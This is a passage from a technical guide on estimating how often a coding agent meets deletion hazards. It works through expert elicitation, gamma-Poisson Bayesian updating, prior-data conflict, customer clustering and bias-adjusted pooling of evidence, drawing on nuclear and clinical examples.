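This side effect can become severe when experts are very uncertain. In the pipe study, widening everyone's intervals raised the average frequency by more than the analysts thought they could support, so they widened only the intervals of panel members who had given unusually narrow ones.

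### Combining several experts

When several experts give distributions, the developer has to merge them into one. Under the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the experts first write down their own judgements, then meet with a facilitator to discuss their reasons and agree on one distribution that an impartial observer of the discussion might hold. All the experts have then examined the prior, but they have to be available at the same time, and a senior or talkative expert may sway the others.

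In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss them without having to agree, and then revise them privately. The analyst averages the revised estimates. Experts also choose the confidence level for their own range. An expert who is about 80% sure that the frequency is between 1 and 8 has nearly the same gamma prior as the expert who gave 0.7 to 9.5 with 90% confidence, so the analyst can convert one form into the other.

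Roger Cooke's classical method weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows. Experts get more weight if their intervals are narrow and contain the true answer about as often as they should. For a coding agent, a seed question might be how many of last month's sessions with the previous model contained a recursive deletion command, which the developer can look up in the telemetry.

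A short test cannot reliably separate good experts from poor ones, which weakens the case for earned weights over equal ones. With 10 seed questions, an expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 38% chance that 8 or more of them will contain it. Van Noortwijk and colleagues, one of whom is Cooke, say that his weights have proved useful in practice but need more observations than their engineers could usually provide. They also reject letting experts rate themselves or each other, because nobody has defined what a fair rating would be.

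They proposed instead choosing the weights that best explain whatever failure data exist. In their made-up example, 2 of 10 components had failed and the other 8 had been replaced during maintenance. The method gave one of the four experts 81% of the weight and two of them almost none. Two failures are very little evidence for giving half the panel almost no weight.

A comparison of these methods also has to score them on questions that weren't used to set the weights, because reusing the seed questions gives weights earned by performance an unfair advantage. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) compared Cooke's method, SHELF and equal weights using seed questions. Cooke's method did better than SHELF on the Brier score, while SHELF did better on the logarithmic and quadratic scores. Equal weights were quicker and simpler but gave less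 improvement over the individual experts. For a developer with three or four experts and few seed questions, equal weights after a discussion are a reasonable default.

Whatever the method, an analyst should not simply add up the experts' weights. Four engineers who have read the same incident reports do not have four times the evidence of one. In van Noortwijk and colleagues' example, each of four experts described 100 imaginary components, but the person using their answers was so unsure of the result that the whole panel counted as only about 34 virtual observations.

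### An example with very rare events

The nuclear study was much larger. US rules require a reactor's emergency cooling to cope with a complete rupture of its largest pipe, and the regulator wanted to know whether it would be sensible to design for a smaller break instead. No large break had ever occurred, so the regulator could not estimate the frequency of such breaks from counts alone.

Its staff first tried the method on themselves. They found that people who filled in the questionnaire alone gave poorer answers and that a single forecast over 35 years was too difficult. For the real study they considered 55 candidates and chose 12, each with at least 25 years of relevant experience. The panel included people from reactor vendors, research laboratories and European regulators, partly so that no single employer's interests would dominate.

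At its first meeting, the panel defined the accident, divided it into six sizes and listed what could cause it, such as particular pipes, materials and kinds of corrosion. Several members then calculated frequencies for a few well-defined base cases, using past records and models of how cracks grow. The other members started their estimates from these frequencies. For each important cause, each expert judged how many times more or less often it would lead to a break than the base case, and gave a lower bound, a middle value, an upper bound and the reasons.

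The experts gave their answers in day-long individual interviews. The staff combined each expert's ratios into total frequencies and presented these to the whole panel, whose members could then change their answers. The final group estimate was the geometric mean of the individual estimates.

For the smallest breaks, the panel's estimates can be compared with operating records. In boiling water reactors, the panel's average was 6.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, and the recorded rate was 5.5. In pressurised water reactors, the figures were 73 and 36. Most of those accidents were ruptures of steam generator tubes, and without them the panel's estimate was 19 and the recorded rate was 4. The panel had deliberately raised its estimate because a newly recognised form of corrosion was attacking small components.

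This agreement is encouraging but not an independent test, since many of the experts started from the same operating records. The estimates for large breaks lack even this check. For the largest break in a pressurised water reactor, the median was about 1 in 800 million reactor-years, and the upper bound was about 2,300 times the lower bound. The experts largely agreed on the causes but disagreed widely on the numbers.

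The choice of average made more difference than any other choice in the analysis. Suppose three experts estimate 1, 4 and 40 deletion hazards per 10,000 sessions. The geometric mean is 5.4 and the arithmetic mean is 15. If the developer thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected frequency is 15, which is the number to use for expected harm. But that number comes almost entirely from one expert's estimate. The geometric mean is closer to the middle estimate, but the highest estimate has much less effect on it, even though that estimate may be correct. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not recommend one set of results for every purpose, and its staff considered all of them when choosing a pipe size.

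Eide and colleagues later turned some of these estimates into gamma priors. For small breaks in pressurised water reactors, excluding steam generator tubes, they obtained a shape of 0.382 and a rate of 195.2 reactor-years. The whole panel's judgement counted as about four tenths of an accident in 195 reactor-years, which is roughly three years of operation by all US reactors of that type. When they updated this prior, they used only records from 2004 onwards, because the panel already knew the earlier ones. A developer should likewise note which pilots and logs each expert has seen, to avoid counting the same data twice.

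Eide and colleagues matched the mean and the ratio of the upper bound to the median. The fit was good in the middle, but the lower bound came out nearly 50 times below the panel's own figure for almost the same quantity. That probably does little harm in a reactor model, where the mean and the upper tail matter most, but a coding expert who saw such a lower bound might well object.

### Can anyone be an expert on a new agent?

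The nuclear experts had decades of experience with pipes, but nobody has more than a few months with the latest coding agent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where 22 specialists discussed this problem for large-scale risks such as cyberattacks. People who understand both a risk and current AI are rare, and even they struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate on. Some participants suggested using good general forecasters instead, but others doubted that this would work for highly technical questions.

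Eliciting expert judgement also takes considerable time. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the IDEA protocol to estimate how much language models help cyberattackers. A single risk model can have tens of parameters, and the experts work part-time for up to a month to estimate most of them for about five levels of AI capability. Estimating one hazard frequency takes far less work, but a developer with 50 kinds of hazard would need a similar amount.

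Experts' lack of experience with a new agent weakens some of their estimates more than others. An engineer who has worked with earlier agents can probably judge how often users ask for deletions, and perhaps what share of those requests is ambiguous, but has little basis for predicting hazards that the new agent will create itself, as GPT-5.6 did when it redefined $HOME. The developer can ask about the two kinds of hazard separately and use the previous agent's telemetry as a base case. For example, it can ask whether the new agent will create its own deletion hazards half as often as the previous one, equally often or five times as often. The estimates for agent-created hazards should have much wider intervals. If the experts estimate only the hazards they can list, the total will also be too low.

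### Language models as experts

A language model can answer hundreds of elicitation questions in an hour, so several researchers have tried using one as the expert. Murray and colleagues gave a model five detailed profiles, such as an experienced attack simulator, and averaged its estimates. They checked that it could predict the difficulty of hacking challenges from their descriptions, and that its risk estimates rose with the capability of the imagined AI system and responded sensibly to changes in the attackers and defenders. Its estimates agreed closely with those of one group of human experts and less well with those of another.

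Most of these tests measure whether the answers are coherent, and none compares an estimated attack frequency with an observed one. Jackson and colleagues point out that disagreement between groups of experts makes even the human baseline uncertain.

Other researchers have used questions with known answers. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for population statistics with 95% intervals. Larger models were more accurate, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help, and the models did poorly on specialised health data. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler and Hellton, 2025) compared priors suggested by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the data. The models could predict the direction of an association, but their more definite priors were often too confident and agreed poorly with the data.

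Language models seem to set their intervals too narrow, even more so than human experts. According to Hobor and colleagues (2026), cited in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help* (2026), 95% intervals from eleven language models contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. The nuclear experts' 90% intervals contained it 61% to 82% of the time, although on different questions. If a developer fitted a gamma distribution to a language model's interval, the resulting prior could easily outweigh the data from a whole pilot.

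*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help* proposes keeping the model's central estimate and using the data to set its weight. Before release there may be no data for setting the weight, so the developer could keep the model's mean and choose a small weight by hand. With a mean of 4, a shape of 0.5 and a rate of 0.125 would give the model's estimate the weight of half an event in 1,250 sessions, which even a modest pilot could outweigh.

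Giving a model's estimates a small weight does not remove the problem of circularity, which Jackson and colleagues also raise. The model making the estimates belongs to the same family of systems as the agent being assessed. A model that fails to notice, as an agent, that a folder holds the only copy of a file may also fail to list that situation when it estimates how often hazards occur. Human reviewers can reduce this risk by writing the list of hazards themselves and asking the model only how often each one occurs.

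## How do pilot and deployment counts change the prior?

Once people start using the agent, the developer can count hazardous situations and combine those counts with the experts' prior. If the prior is a gamma distribution and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the update takes only two additions. The result can still be misleading if the counts conflict with the experts' estimates or come mostly from one customer.

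### Adding events and exposure

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed count. For a gamma prior with shape α and rate β, and a count of n in an exposure of E, the product is

P(λ | n) ∝ λⁿ e^(−Eλ) × λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) = λ^(α+n−1) e^(−(β+E)λ)

The factors that don't contain λ drop out because they are the same for every possible frequency. The remaining factors have the same form as the prior, so the posterior is another gamma distribution, with shape α + n and rate β + E.

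In the running example, the expert's prior is gamma(2, 0.5), a gamma distribution with a shape of 2 and a rate of 0.5. Suppose that a pilot of 2,000 sessions (an exposure of 0.2) contains no deletion hazards, and that the first 50,000 sessions after release contain 30 of them.

| Stage | New hazards | New sessions | Distribution | Mean per 10,000 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's prior | – | – | gamma(2, 0.5) | 4.0 | 0.7 to 9.5 |
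| After the pilot | 0 | 2,000 | gamma(2, 0.7) | 2.86 | 0.5 to 6.8 |
| After early deployment | 30 | 50,000 | gamma(32, 5.7) | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.3 |

The developer could also have added all 52,000 sessions at once and reached the same gamma(32, 5.7). Daily and monthly updates therefore give the same result, as long as each session is counted only once.

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate:

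(α + n)/(β + E) = [β/(β + E)] × (α/β) + [E/(β + E)] × (n/E)

The deployment data alone give 30/5 = 6 hazards per 10,000 sessions. Giving this rate a weight of 5/5.7, or 88%, and the post-pilot estimate of 2.86 the other 12% produces a combined estimate of 5.6 hazards per 10,000 sessions.

Small changes like these can change which policy is best. Under the earlier assumptions, the break-even point for asking before a deletion is 3.3 hazards per 10,000 sessions. The expert's mean is above that point, the post-pilot mean is below it, and the deployment counts push the estimate above it again. A developer who retrained the agent at each stage would teach it to ask, then to stop asking, then to ask again. It would be better to wait for more data after the pilot, because choosing the wrong policy near the break-even point wastes little time.

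Nuclear engineers use the same update. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has an example with an industry prior of gamma(1.53, 10.63), where exposure is measured in years of reactor operation. One event in 4.89 years at one plant changes this prior to gamma(2.53, 15.52). The posterior mean is 0.16 events per year, which is closer to the industry average of 0.14 than to the plant's own rate of 0.20 because the plant's record makes up only 32% of the combined exposure.

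Swiss regulations require nuclear plants to make such updates. Many industry priors are lognormal distributions, which have a longer upper tail than the gamma and no simple update formula. Kasperek (2026, *Simple Bayesian Updating by Cross-Entropy Minimization*) replaced them with similar gamma distributions at the Leibstadt plant. The plant's estimated frequency of core damage rose by only 3.7%, but 5% of the component failure rates fell by more than 60% and another 5% rose by more than 45%, partly because of another change in how the plant prepared its data. Choosing a gamma distribution may therefore change the estimate for a single hazard substantially even when it has little effect on the total.

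### What a count of zero shows

A pilot without hazardous situations cannot show that their frequency is zero. Even without a prior, though, the developer can use the zero count to set an upper bound on the frequency. The Poisson probability of a zero count is e^(−λE), which falls to 5% when λE is about 3. A pilot of 2,000 sessions has an exposure of E = 0.2, so if it records no deletion hazards, the 95% upper bound on λ is about 3/0.2 = 15 per 10,000 sessions, nearly four times the expert's estimate. The developer would need 7,500 sessions without a hazard to bring the bound down to 4, and 300,000 to bring it down to 0.1.

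The expert's prior gave a 51% chance that the pilot would find no hazardous situations, so this result is unsurprising and lowers the mean frequency only from 4 to 2.86. There is now a 5% chance that the frequency exceeds 6.8. Without the expert's prior, that threshold would be 15.

If the developer trusts an expert's mean but not the interval around it, the nuclear handbook offers a vague prior that keeps the mean. Its shape is 0.5 and its rate is 0.5 divided by the mean. With a mean of 4, this is gamma(0.5, 0.125), the same distribution that would give a language model's estimate a small weight. The vague prior is less cautious than the expert's here, because the clean pilot cuts the estimate to 1.5, compared with 2.86 under the expert's prior. The choice hardly matters after the 30 hazards in 50,000 sessions, when the estimate is 5.7 under the vague prior and 5.6 under the expert's.

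Idaho National Laboratory's *SPAR Initiating Event Data and Results*, a table of industry averages from 2007, applies this idea to events that had rarely or never happened at American reactors. In 1,282 years of operation, no reactor had completely lost its component cooling water. The laboratory added half an event, which gives a mean of 3.9 per 10,000 years, and set the shape to 0.5. For a partial loss, which had happened once, the mean is three times as high but the shape is still 0.5, so a single plant's record can easily move the estimate. According to a comment in the table, some events had come close to a complete loss. Developers could record near misses as well, since a zero count leaves them out.

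Vague priors have sometimes predicted poorly. In *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018) used nine methods to estimate the failure rates of five kinds of reactor component from records for 1998 to 2000, then compared the estimates with the rates observed from 2001 to 2015. Two vague priors, one of them the kind that keeps a chosen mean, had the largest errors. Using each plant's raw failure rate as the estimate was more accurate. This is a good reason to use a vague prior only when there is no better evidence for an informative one.

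After many hours with no events, the estimate depends heavily on the prior's lower tail, which experts find hard to judge. *Discrepancy in the Results Generated from Bayesian Update of Lognormal Distributions* (Lin and Johnson, 2016) compares a lognormal and a gamma prior with the same variance and the same mean of one failure per 100,000 hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the two estimates were almost equal. After a million hours, the lognormal estimate was more than five times the gamma estimate, because such a wide gamma distribution puts much more probability on rates close to zero. A developer with a very wide prior and a long record without hazardous situations should try both distributions before reporting a very low frequency.

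Published failure rates of 0% need even more care. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examines safety results reported by AI developers, warns that a rate of 0% does not establish that there were no failures unless the developer gives the denominator and the rounding rule. For example, 4 failures in 10,000 runs would round to 0.0%. Repeated attempts at a task are also not independent trials, so a developer whose agent handles one cluttered folder safely 100 times has learned little about other folders.

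Hazards that nobody thought to list also have a count of zero. The Good-Turing estimate gives the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If three kinds of hazard have each occurred exactly once in 50,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 3/50,000, or 0.6 per 10,000.

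*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it, so it suits a pilot that a team watches every day and may stop at any time. The bound was substantially tighter than two bounds built on the Good-Turing estimate when tested on agent failures that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified in SWE-chat sessions. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment differs from how developers would test an agent before release. The bound covers only failures that the judge model detects.

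### When the counts contradict the prior

Suppose instead that the first 1,000 deployment sessions contain 5 deletion hazards. The observed rate is then 50 per 10,000 sessions, compared with the post-pilot estimate of 2.86. The plain update gives (2 + 5)/(0.7 + 0.1) = 8.75 per 10,000, with a 90% interval of 4.1 to 14.8.

Neither source supports this answer. The post-pilot prior gave only a 1.6% chance that the frequency was above 8.75. If the frequency were exactly 8.75, the chance of finding 5 or more hazards in 1,000 sessions would be 0.2%. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) attributes the problem to the update, which averages the conflicting sources and produces a narrow posterior that gives a false sense of certainty.

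The developer can detect such a conflict before updating, by calculating how probable the count was under the prior. This requires averaging the Poisson probability over all the frequencies that the prior allows, which results in a negative binomial distribution:

P(n) = [Γ(α + n)/(n! Γ(α))] × [β/(β + E)]^α × [E/(β + E)]ⁿ

Under a gamma(2, 0.7) prior, the chance of meeting no hazards in 1,000 sessions is 77%, of meeting one 19%, of meeting two 3.6%, and of meeting five or more 0.016%. According to Kasperek, nuclear analysts commonly treat a probability below 5% as a serious discrepancy. Idaho National Laboratory tells users of its table to check that their data are consistent with its distributions before updating them, and Lin and Johnson recommend that software automatically warn users when the data and prior conflict.

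A developer who tracks 50 kinds of hazard would see two or three warnings at the 0.05 level even if every prior were right. A warning is therefore a reason to look at the sessions before concluding that the prior is wrong. The cause may be a duplicate record, a changed counting rule or test traffic. If the count is correct, the expert may have been thinking of different users.

A mixture prior allows for that possibility in advance. The developer could give 90% of the weight to the post-pilot prior and 10% to a vague one:

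p(λ) = 0.9 × gamma(2, 0.7) + 0.1 × gamma(0.5, 0.05)

The vague component has a mean of 10 but carries only as much weight as 500 sessions of data, and its 90% interval runs from almost zero to 38. After 5 hazards in 1,000 sessions, the developer first updates each component in the usual way. The vague component becomes gamma(5.5, 0.15), with a mean of 36.7, and the other becomes gamma(7, 0.8), with a mean of 8.75.

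The weights change too. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, give the standard formula:

new weight = w × m₁ / [w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₂]

Here w is the original weight of the informative component, and m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities of the observed count under the informative and vague components. A count of exactly 5 had a probability of 0.00014 under the post-pilot prior and 0.0187 under the vague one, about 130 times higher. The weight of the post-pilot prior falls from 90% to 6%, and the estimate becomes 0.06 × 8.75 + 0.94 × 36.7, or about 35. If the 1,000 sessions had contained no hazards, the mixture would have given 2.6 and the plain update 2.5, so this protection changes the estimate very little when the expert is right.

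### Is the mixing weight arbitrary?

An obvious objection is that the developer made up the 10%. Weru and colleagues themselves call the choice of weight subjective. How much it matters depends on the size of the conflict:

| Hazards in 1,000 sessions | Plain update | Mixture, 1% vague | Mixture, 10% vague | Mixture, 50% vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 13.5 |
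| 3 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 14.8 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 24.8 | 34.9 | 36.5 |

With no hazards, the weight hardly matters. With 5, any weight from 10% to 50% gives an estimate of about 35, and even a 1% weight gives almost three times the plain update's estimate. The objection is strongest for 2 or 3 hazards, where the data are surprising but do not rule out the expert's view. Weru and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated drug trials that combined 20 new patients with data from 15 earlier ones. The weight affected the rate of false positives under moderate conflict but not under extreme conflict.

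The weight at least has a clear meaning, so its value can be debated. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets a weight of 0.2 on the vague component as a 20% chance that the old and new data conflict. On that interpretation, 10% may be too low for an expert's prior, because 31% of the experts' 90% intervals in the nuclear elicitation exercise missed the truth. A miss can be small, though, and doesn't necessarily make the whole prior useless.

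Some methods set the weight automatically, but they still require a subjective choice. As *WOW* (2025) explains, the user must specify how large a difference would matter in practice for one method, and how improbable the data must be before the prior loses influence for another. Putting a probability distribution on the weight doesn't help either, at least for a single hazard, because the mixture is linear in the weight and so depends only on its average.

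The spread of the vague component also matters, and it can be too wide. Suppose the developer replaces the vague component with gamma(1, 0.0001), which has a mean of one hazard per session. Almost all of its probability is on very high frequencies, so it gives a count of 3 in 1,000 sessions an even lower probability than the expert's prior does. The estimate for 3 hazards then drops from 14.8 to 6.9, close to the result of the plain update. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) recommends choosing the weight and the spread together and basing the weight on expert opinion.

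Another option is to use a set of priors, as *Sets of Priors* and *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) propose. For example, the developer could take every gamma prior with a mean between 2 and 6 hazards per 10,000 sessions and a weight between 2,000 and 20,000 sessions. One hazard in 1,000 sessions would give posterior means from 2.4 to 7.3, and 5 hazards would give means from 4.3 to 20.7. The wider range shows the conflict between the prior and the data. But the importance weight in training must be a single number, so the developer still has to pick a point in the range.

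The mixture is therefore the more practical choice for training, as long as the developer fixes the weight before looking at the counts. According to Becaris Publishing, the US Food and Drug Administration similarly expects companies to specify priors in advance, check for conflict and repeat the analysis with plausible alternatives, in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A developer could show the results under alternative priors by reporting a row of the table above. For 3 hazards with 10% on the vague component, it should also report that 14.8 is an average of two about equally probable cases, with means of 6.3 and 23.3.

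### Events that come from one customer

All these calculations assume that hazards occur independently, but a single customer's nightly script can break that assumption. Suppose the 50,000 sessions come from 500 customers with 100 sessions each. One customer has 11 of the 30 hazards, another has 4, and 15 customers have one each. The mean is 0.06 hazards per customer, and the variance would be about the same under a Poisson distribution. The actual variance is 0.30, five times the mean.

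The negative binomial distribution can describe such counts. It appeared earlier as the result of averaging over an uncertain frequency, and here the frequency differs between customers. *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates* (2026) uses it for asthma trials, where some patients have more attacks than others. For the same average count μ, the variance is μ under a Poisson distribution and μ + φμ² under a negative binomial, where φ measures how much the individual rates differ. When φ is zero, the two distributions are the same. For the 500 customers, φ is about 67.

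With that φ and the post-pilot prior, the estimate is 5.1 hazards per 10,000 sessions, with a 90% interval of 2.9 to 8.1. The Poisson model gave an estimate of 5.6 and an interval of 4.1 to 7.3, which is much too narrow. The estimate moves towards the prior because clustered data carry less information. A rough shortcut is to divide both the events and the exposure by the ratio of variance to mean. That turns 30 hazards in 50,000 sessions into 6 in 10,000, and the update gives gamma(8, 1.7), with a mean of 4.7 and an interval of 2.3 to 7.7.

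The ratio is hard to estimate because it may depend on a few customers. Without the customer who had 11 hazards, it would fall from 5 to 1.6. Evidence from other areas also varies. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance mathematics to software subscriptions, reports variances of 3 to 20 times the mean for AI usage, with most customers using little and a minority using a lot. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), monthly counts of autonomous vehicle incidents had a variance only 1.2 times the mean, and the negative binomial fitted hardly better than the Poisson. The extra variation was larger when incidents were counted by the date they were reported. Neither result concerns hazardous situations for coding agents, so a developer has to calculate the ratio from its own logs, using the date of each session and counting repeated attempts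 at the same blocked deletion as one event.

Idaho National Laboratory seems to have allowed for clustering. Boiling water reactors had completely lost their instrument air 3 times in 343 years of operation, each time at a different plant, and the laboratory gave this event a shape of 3.5 and a rate of 343. Pressurised water reactors had also had 3 losses, in 357 years, but two of them were at the same plant, so the laboratory cut the shape to 0.5 and the rate to 51. Both means are about one loss per 100 years, but the clustered record gets about a seventh of the weight.

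A pilot with no hazards is weaker evidence of a low rate when hazards are concentrated among a few customers. At 6 hazards per 10,000 sessions, a Poisson model gives a 30% chance of seeing none in 2,000 sessions. If those sessions come from 20 customers chosen at random from the 500, the chance rises to about 50%, because only 17 of the 500 have any hazards. A pilot with 200 customers and 10 sessions each would be more informative than one with 20 customers and 100 sessions each, even though both cover 2,000 sessions.

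Clustered events can also look like a conflict with the prior. If all 5 hazards in the first 1,000 sessions came from one customer, the developer has seen one affected customer rather than five independent events. The post-pilot prior gave a 23% chance of at least one event, so one affected customer is no reason to abandon the expert's view. The developer should check which customers the events came from before using a mixture prior that raises the estimate to 35.

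Repeats should still be counted, since each one could destroy files. The developer can estimate how many customers meet the hazard and how often each affected customer meets it, then multiply the two. It can also deal with the largest customer separately. If that customer repairs the script behind the 11 hazards, the other 19 give an estimate of (2 + 19)/5.7, or about 3.7 per 10,000 sessions.

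## How should biased sources be weighted against each other?

Adding up events and exposure gives a sound estimate only if all the counts come from the target deployment, and before release none of them do. Suppose the developer of the coding agent has three indirect estimates of how often deletion hazards occur. A search of public session logs for situations like those in a benchmark gives 20 per 10,000 sessions, an earlier product gives 3, and use by the company's own staff gives 5. The log search has the most data, so it would dominate an estimate that pooled the sources by sample size, even though it is probably the least accurate. Dropping it would discard some useful information.

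Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine trials that differ in quality and in the patients they enrolled. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) propose keeping every source, correcting each result for its expected bias, and giving less weight to results whose bias is hard to predict.

### Judging the bias of each source

In this method, the analyst first defines the target exactly. For the coding agent, the target might be the number of deletion hazards per 10,000 sessions in the first three months after general release, under the narrow counting rule and with the default sandbox settings. The analyst then imagines an ideal version of each source, with the same aim and covering the same people as the real one, but without errors. The ideal log search would find every benchmark-like situation in the same public logs, with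 no false matches.

Measurement bias is the gap between the actual source and its ideal version, including any false matches, and relevance bias is the gap between that ideal version and the target. For example, even a perfect search of developers' sessions would count some situations that threaten no valuable data, and those developers may work differently from the agent's future users. Either bias can be larger. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) points out that a randomised trial with unrepresentative patients can be more biased than an observational study with weaker controls.

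Different people can judge the two biases. Turner and colleagues recommend that those who judge relevance not see the results, since they need only a description of the ideal version. Someone who knows that the search gave 20 and expects a frequency near 5 could easily decide that the search result is four times too high, and the adjusted figure would then just repeat that expectation.

For each bias, an assessor marks a range that is twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it (a 67% range). Turner and colleagues chose this level because people tend to judge moderate ranges better than ranges that should almost always contain the true value. The calculations use natural logarithms because most biases multiply a frequency, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Suppose an assessor thinks the search result is between 1.5 and 11 times too high. The logarithms of these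 limits are about 0.4 and 2.4. The expected bias is their midpoint, 1.4, which corresponds to a factor of about 4. The standard deviation of the bias is half the distance between the two logarithms, or 1.0.

False positives add to the measured frequency rather than multiplying it. If a labelling model wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless sessions, it adds about 10 false hazards per 10,000 sessions, whether the true frequency is 1 or 50 per 10,000. The developer should subtract the estimated number of false hazards before taking logarithms.

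For source i, let yᵢ be the logarithm of the observed rate, mᵢ the expected bias, sᵢ² the sampling variance and bᵢ² the variance of the bias. The pooled estimate is

log λ = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + bᵢ² + τ²)

The sampling variance of the log of a rate is roughly one divided by the number of events. If measurement and relevance bias are independent, bᵢ² is the sum of their variances. The last term, τ², is the variance from unidentified differences between the sources. The analyst estimates it from how much the results still differ after adjustment. The standard deviation of the pooled estimate is 1/√(Σwᵢ).

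### A medical case

Turner and colleagues applied the method to studies of anti-D immunoglobulin, which doctors inject during pregnancy to stop Rhesus-negative women from producing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence had found 11 relevant studies but relied mainly on the two it considered most relevant. Turner and colleagues used eight, only one of which was randomised. The four researchers judged the biases themselves.

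Without adjustment, the pooled odds ratio was 0.28, so the injection appeared to cut the odds of sensitisation by 72%. Adjustment lowered the ratio to 0.25, a shift of about 10% on the log scale, and almost tripled its variance, widening the 95% interval from 0.17–0.46 to 0.11–0.56. Precision fell as much as if about 60% of the sensitisation cases had been removed from the data, but the evidence for the treatment remained strong.

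The two studies behind the official guidance were among the most affected by the adjustment. They were precise, so uncertainty about bias made up a larger part of their total uncertainty. The choice of assessor mattered less, as the four assessors' separate judgements gave odds ratios between 0.25 and 0.31. Nobody knows the true effect, so the case shows that the method is workable but not that it brings the answer closer to the truth. The method also takes time, as each assessor needed at least two hours per study and one person spent another three hours or more on a checklist of possible biases.

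### Three sources for deletion hazards

Suppose the assessors expect the log search to give far too high a rate for the coding agent because many of its matches are harmless. They expect the earlier product's rate to be too low because that product confined the agent to one project folder. Staff use the new agent much as customers will, so the assessors see no reason to expect a bias in either direction from staff use.

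| Source | Hazards counted | Rate per 10,000 | Expected bias | Adjusted rate | Sampling SD | Bias SD | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search based on a benchmark | 100 in 50,000 sessions | 20 | 4 times too high | 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 16% |
| Earlier product | 25 in 83,000 sessions | 3 | 1.5 times too low | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Staff use | 2 in 4,000 sessions | 5 | None | 5 | 0.71 | 0.3 | 28% |

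The earlier product has a total variance of 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29, so its weight is 1/0.29, or 3.4. The weights for the search and staff use are 1.0 and 1.7. Dividing each weight by their sum of 6.1 gives the percentages in the table. The pooled estimate is 4.7 hazards per 10,000 sessions, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 10.4.

If the developer had ignored bias and weighted the sources by sampling error alone, 79% of the weight would have gone to the search and less than 2% to staff use. The estimate would have been 13.5, with an interval from 11.3 to 16.0. This interval is narrow, but it contains none of the three source rates.

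A standard random-effects model, which medical researchers often use when studies disagree, would avoid the false precision. Because the sources disagree, the model's estimate of the leftover variance is large, and it gives 6.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 32. However, it treats the direction of each source's error as unpredictable, so it does not use the developer's knowledge that the search's estimate is probably too high and the earlier product's too low.

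The adjusted rates of 5, 4.5 and 5 are so close that the estimated leftover variance is zero. In a real case, this should make the developer suspicious, because three independent sources would agree this closely less than 1% of the time if the standard deviations in the table were right. The assessors may have seen the rates and chosen bias factors that brought them together. Three sources are also too few to estimate leftover variance well. Adding a leftover standard deviation of 0.5 by hand would hardly change the estimate but would widen the interval to between 1.7 and 12.9.

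The developer can turn the pooled result into a gamma prior and update it with real counts after release. A shape of 6.6 and a rate of 1.3 approximate the pooled distribution, with a mean of 5.1. The sources cover 137,000 sessions in total but carry only as much weight as 13,000 sessions of the target deployment. An expert's prior can enter the pool as a fourth source if the expert has not already seen the other three. A pilot with no hazardous situations can't be pooled this way, because zero has no logarithm, but the developer can add its exposure to the gamma prior afterwards.

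### Why a larger sample stops helping

A bigger sample reduces a source's sampling variance, sᵢ², but not its bias variance, bᵢ², so the source's weight cannot exceed 1/bᵢ² however much data it has. The sampling variance of the log of a rate is about one divided by the number of events, so this limit can be read as a number of events from the target deployment. The limit is 1 event for a source with a bias standard deviation of 1.0, 4 events at 0.5 and about 11 at 0.3.

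The search's 100 events count as 0.99 of an event, and its bias keeps it from ever counting as more than one. Searching ten times as many logs would only raise the count to 0.999. Having people review a sample of the matches to see how many were real hazards would be more useful. If that halved the bias standard deviation to 0.5, the search would count as 3.8 events. Ten times as much staff use, with 20 hazards in 40,000 sessions, would raise that source from 1.7 events to 7.1.

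A source's weight depends on how uncertain its bias is, not on how large the bias is expected to be. If the developer knew that a source's estimate was exactly ten times too high, dividing it by ten would make it as useful as an unbiased one.

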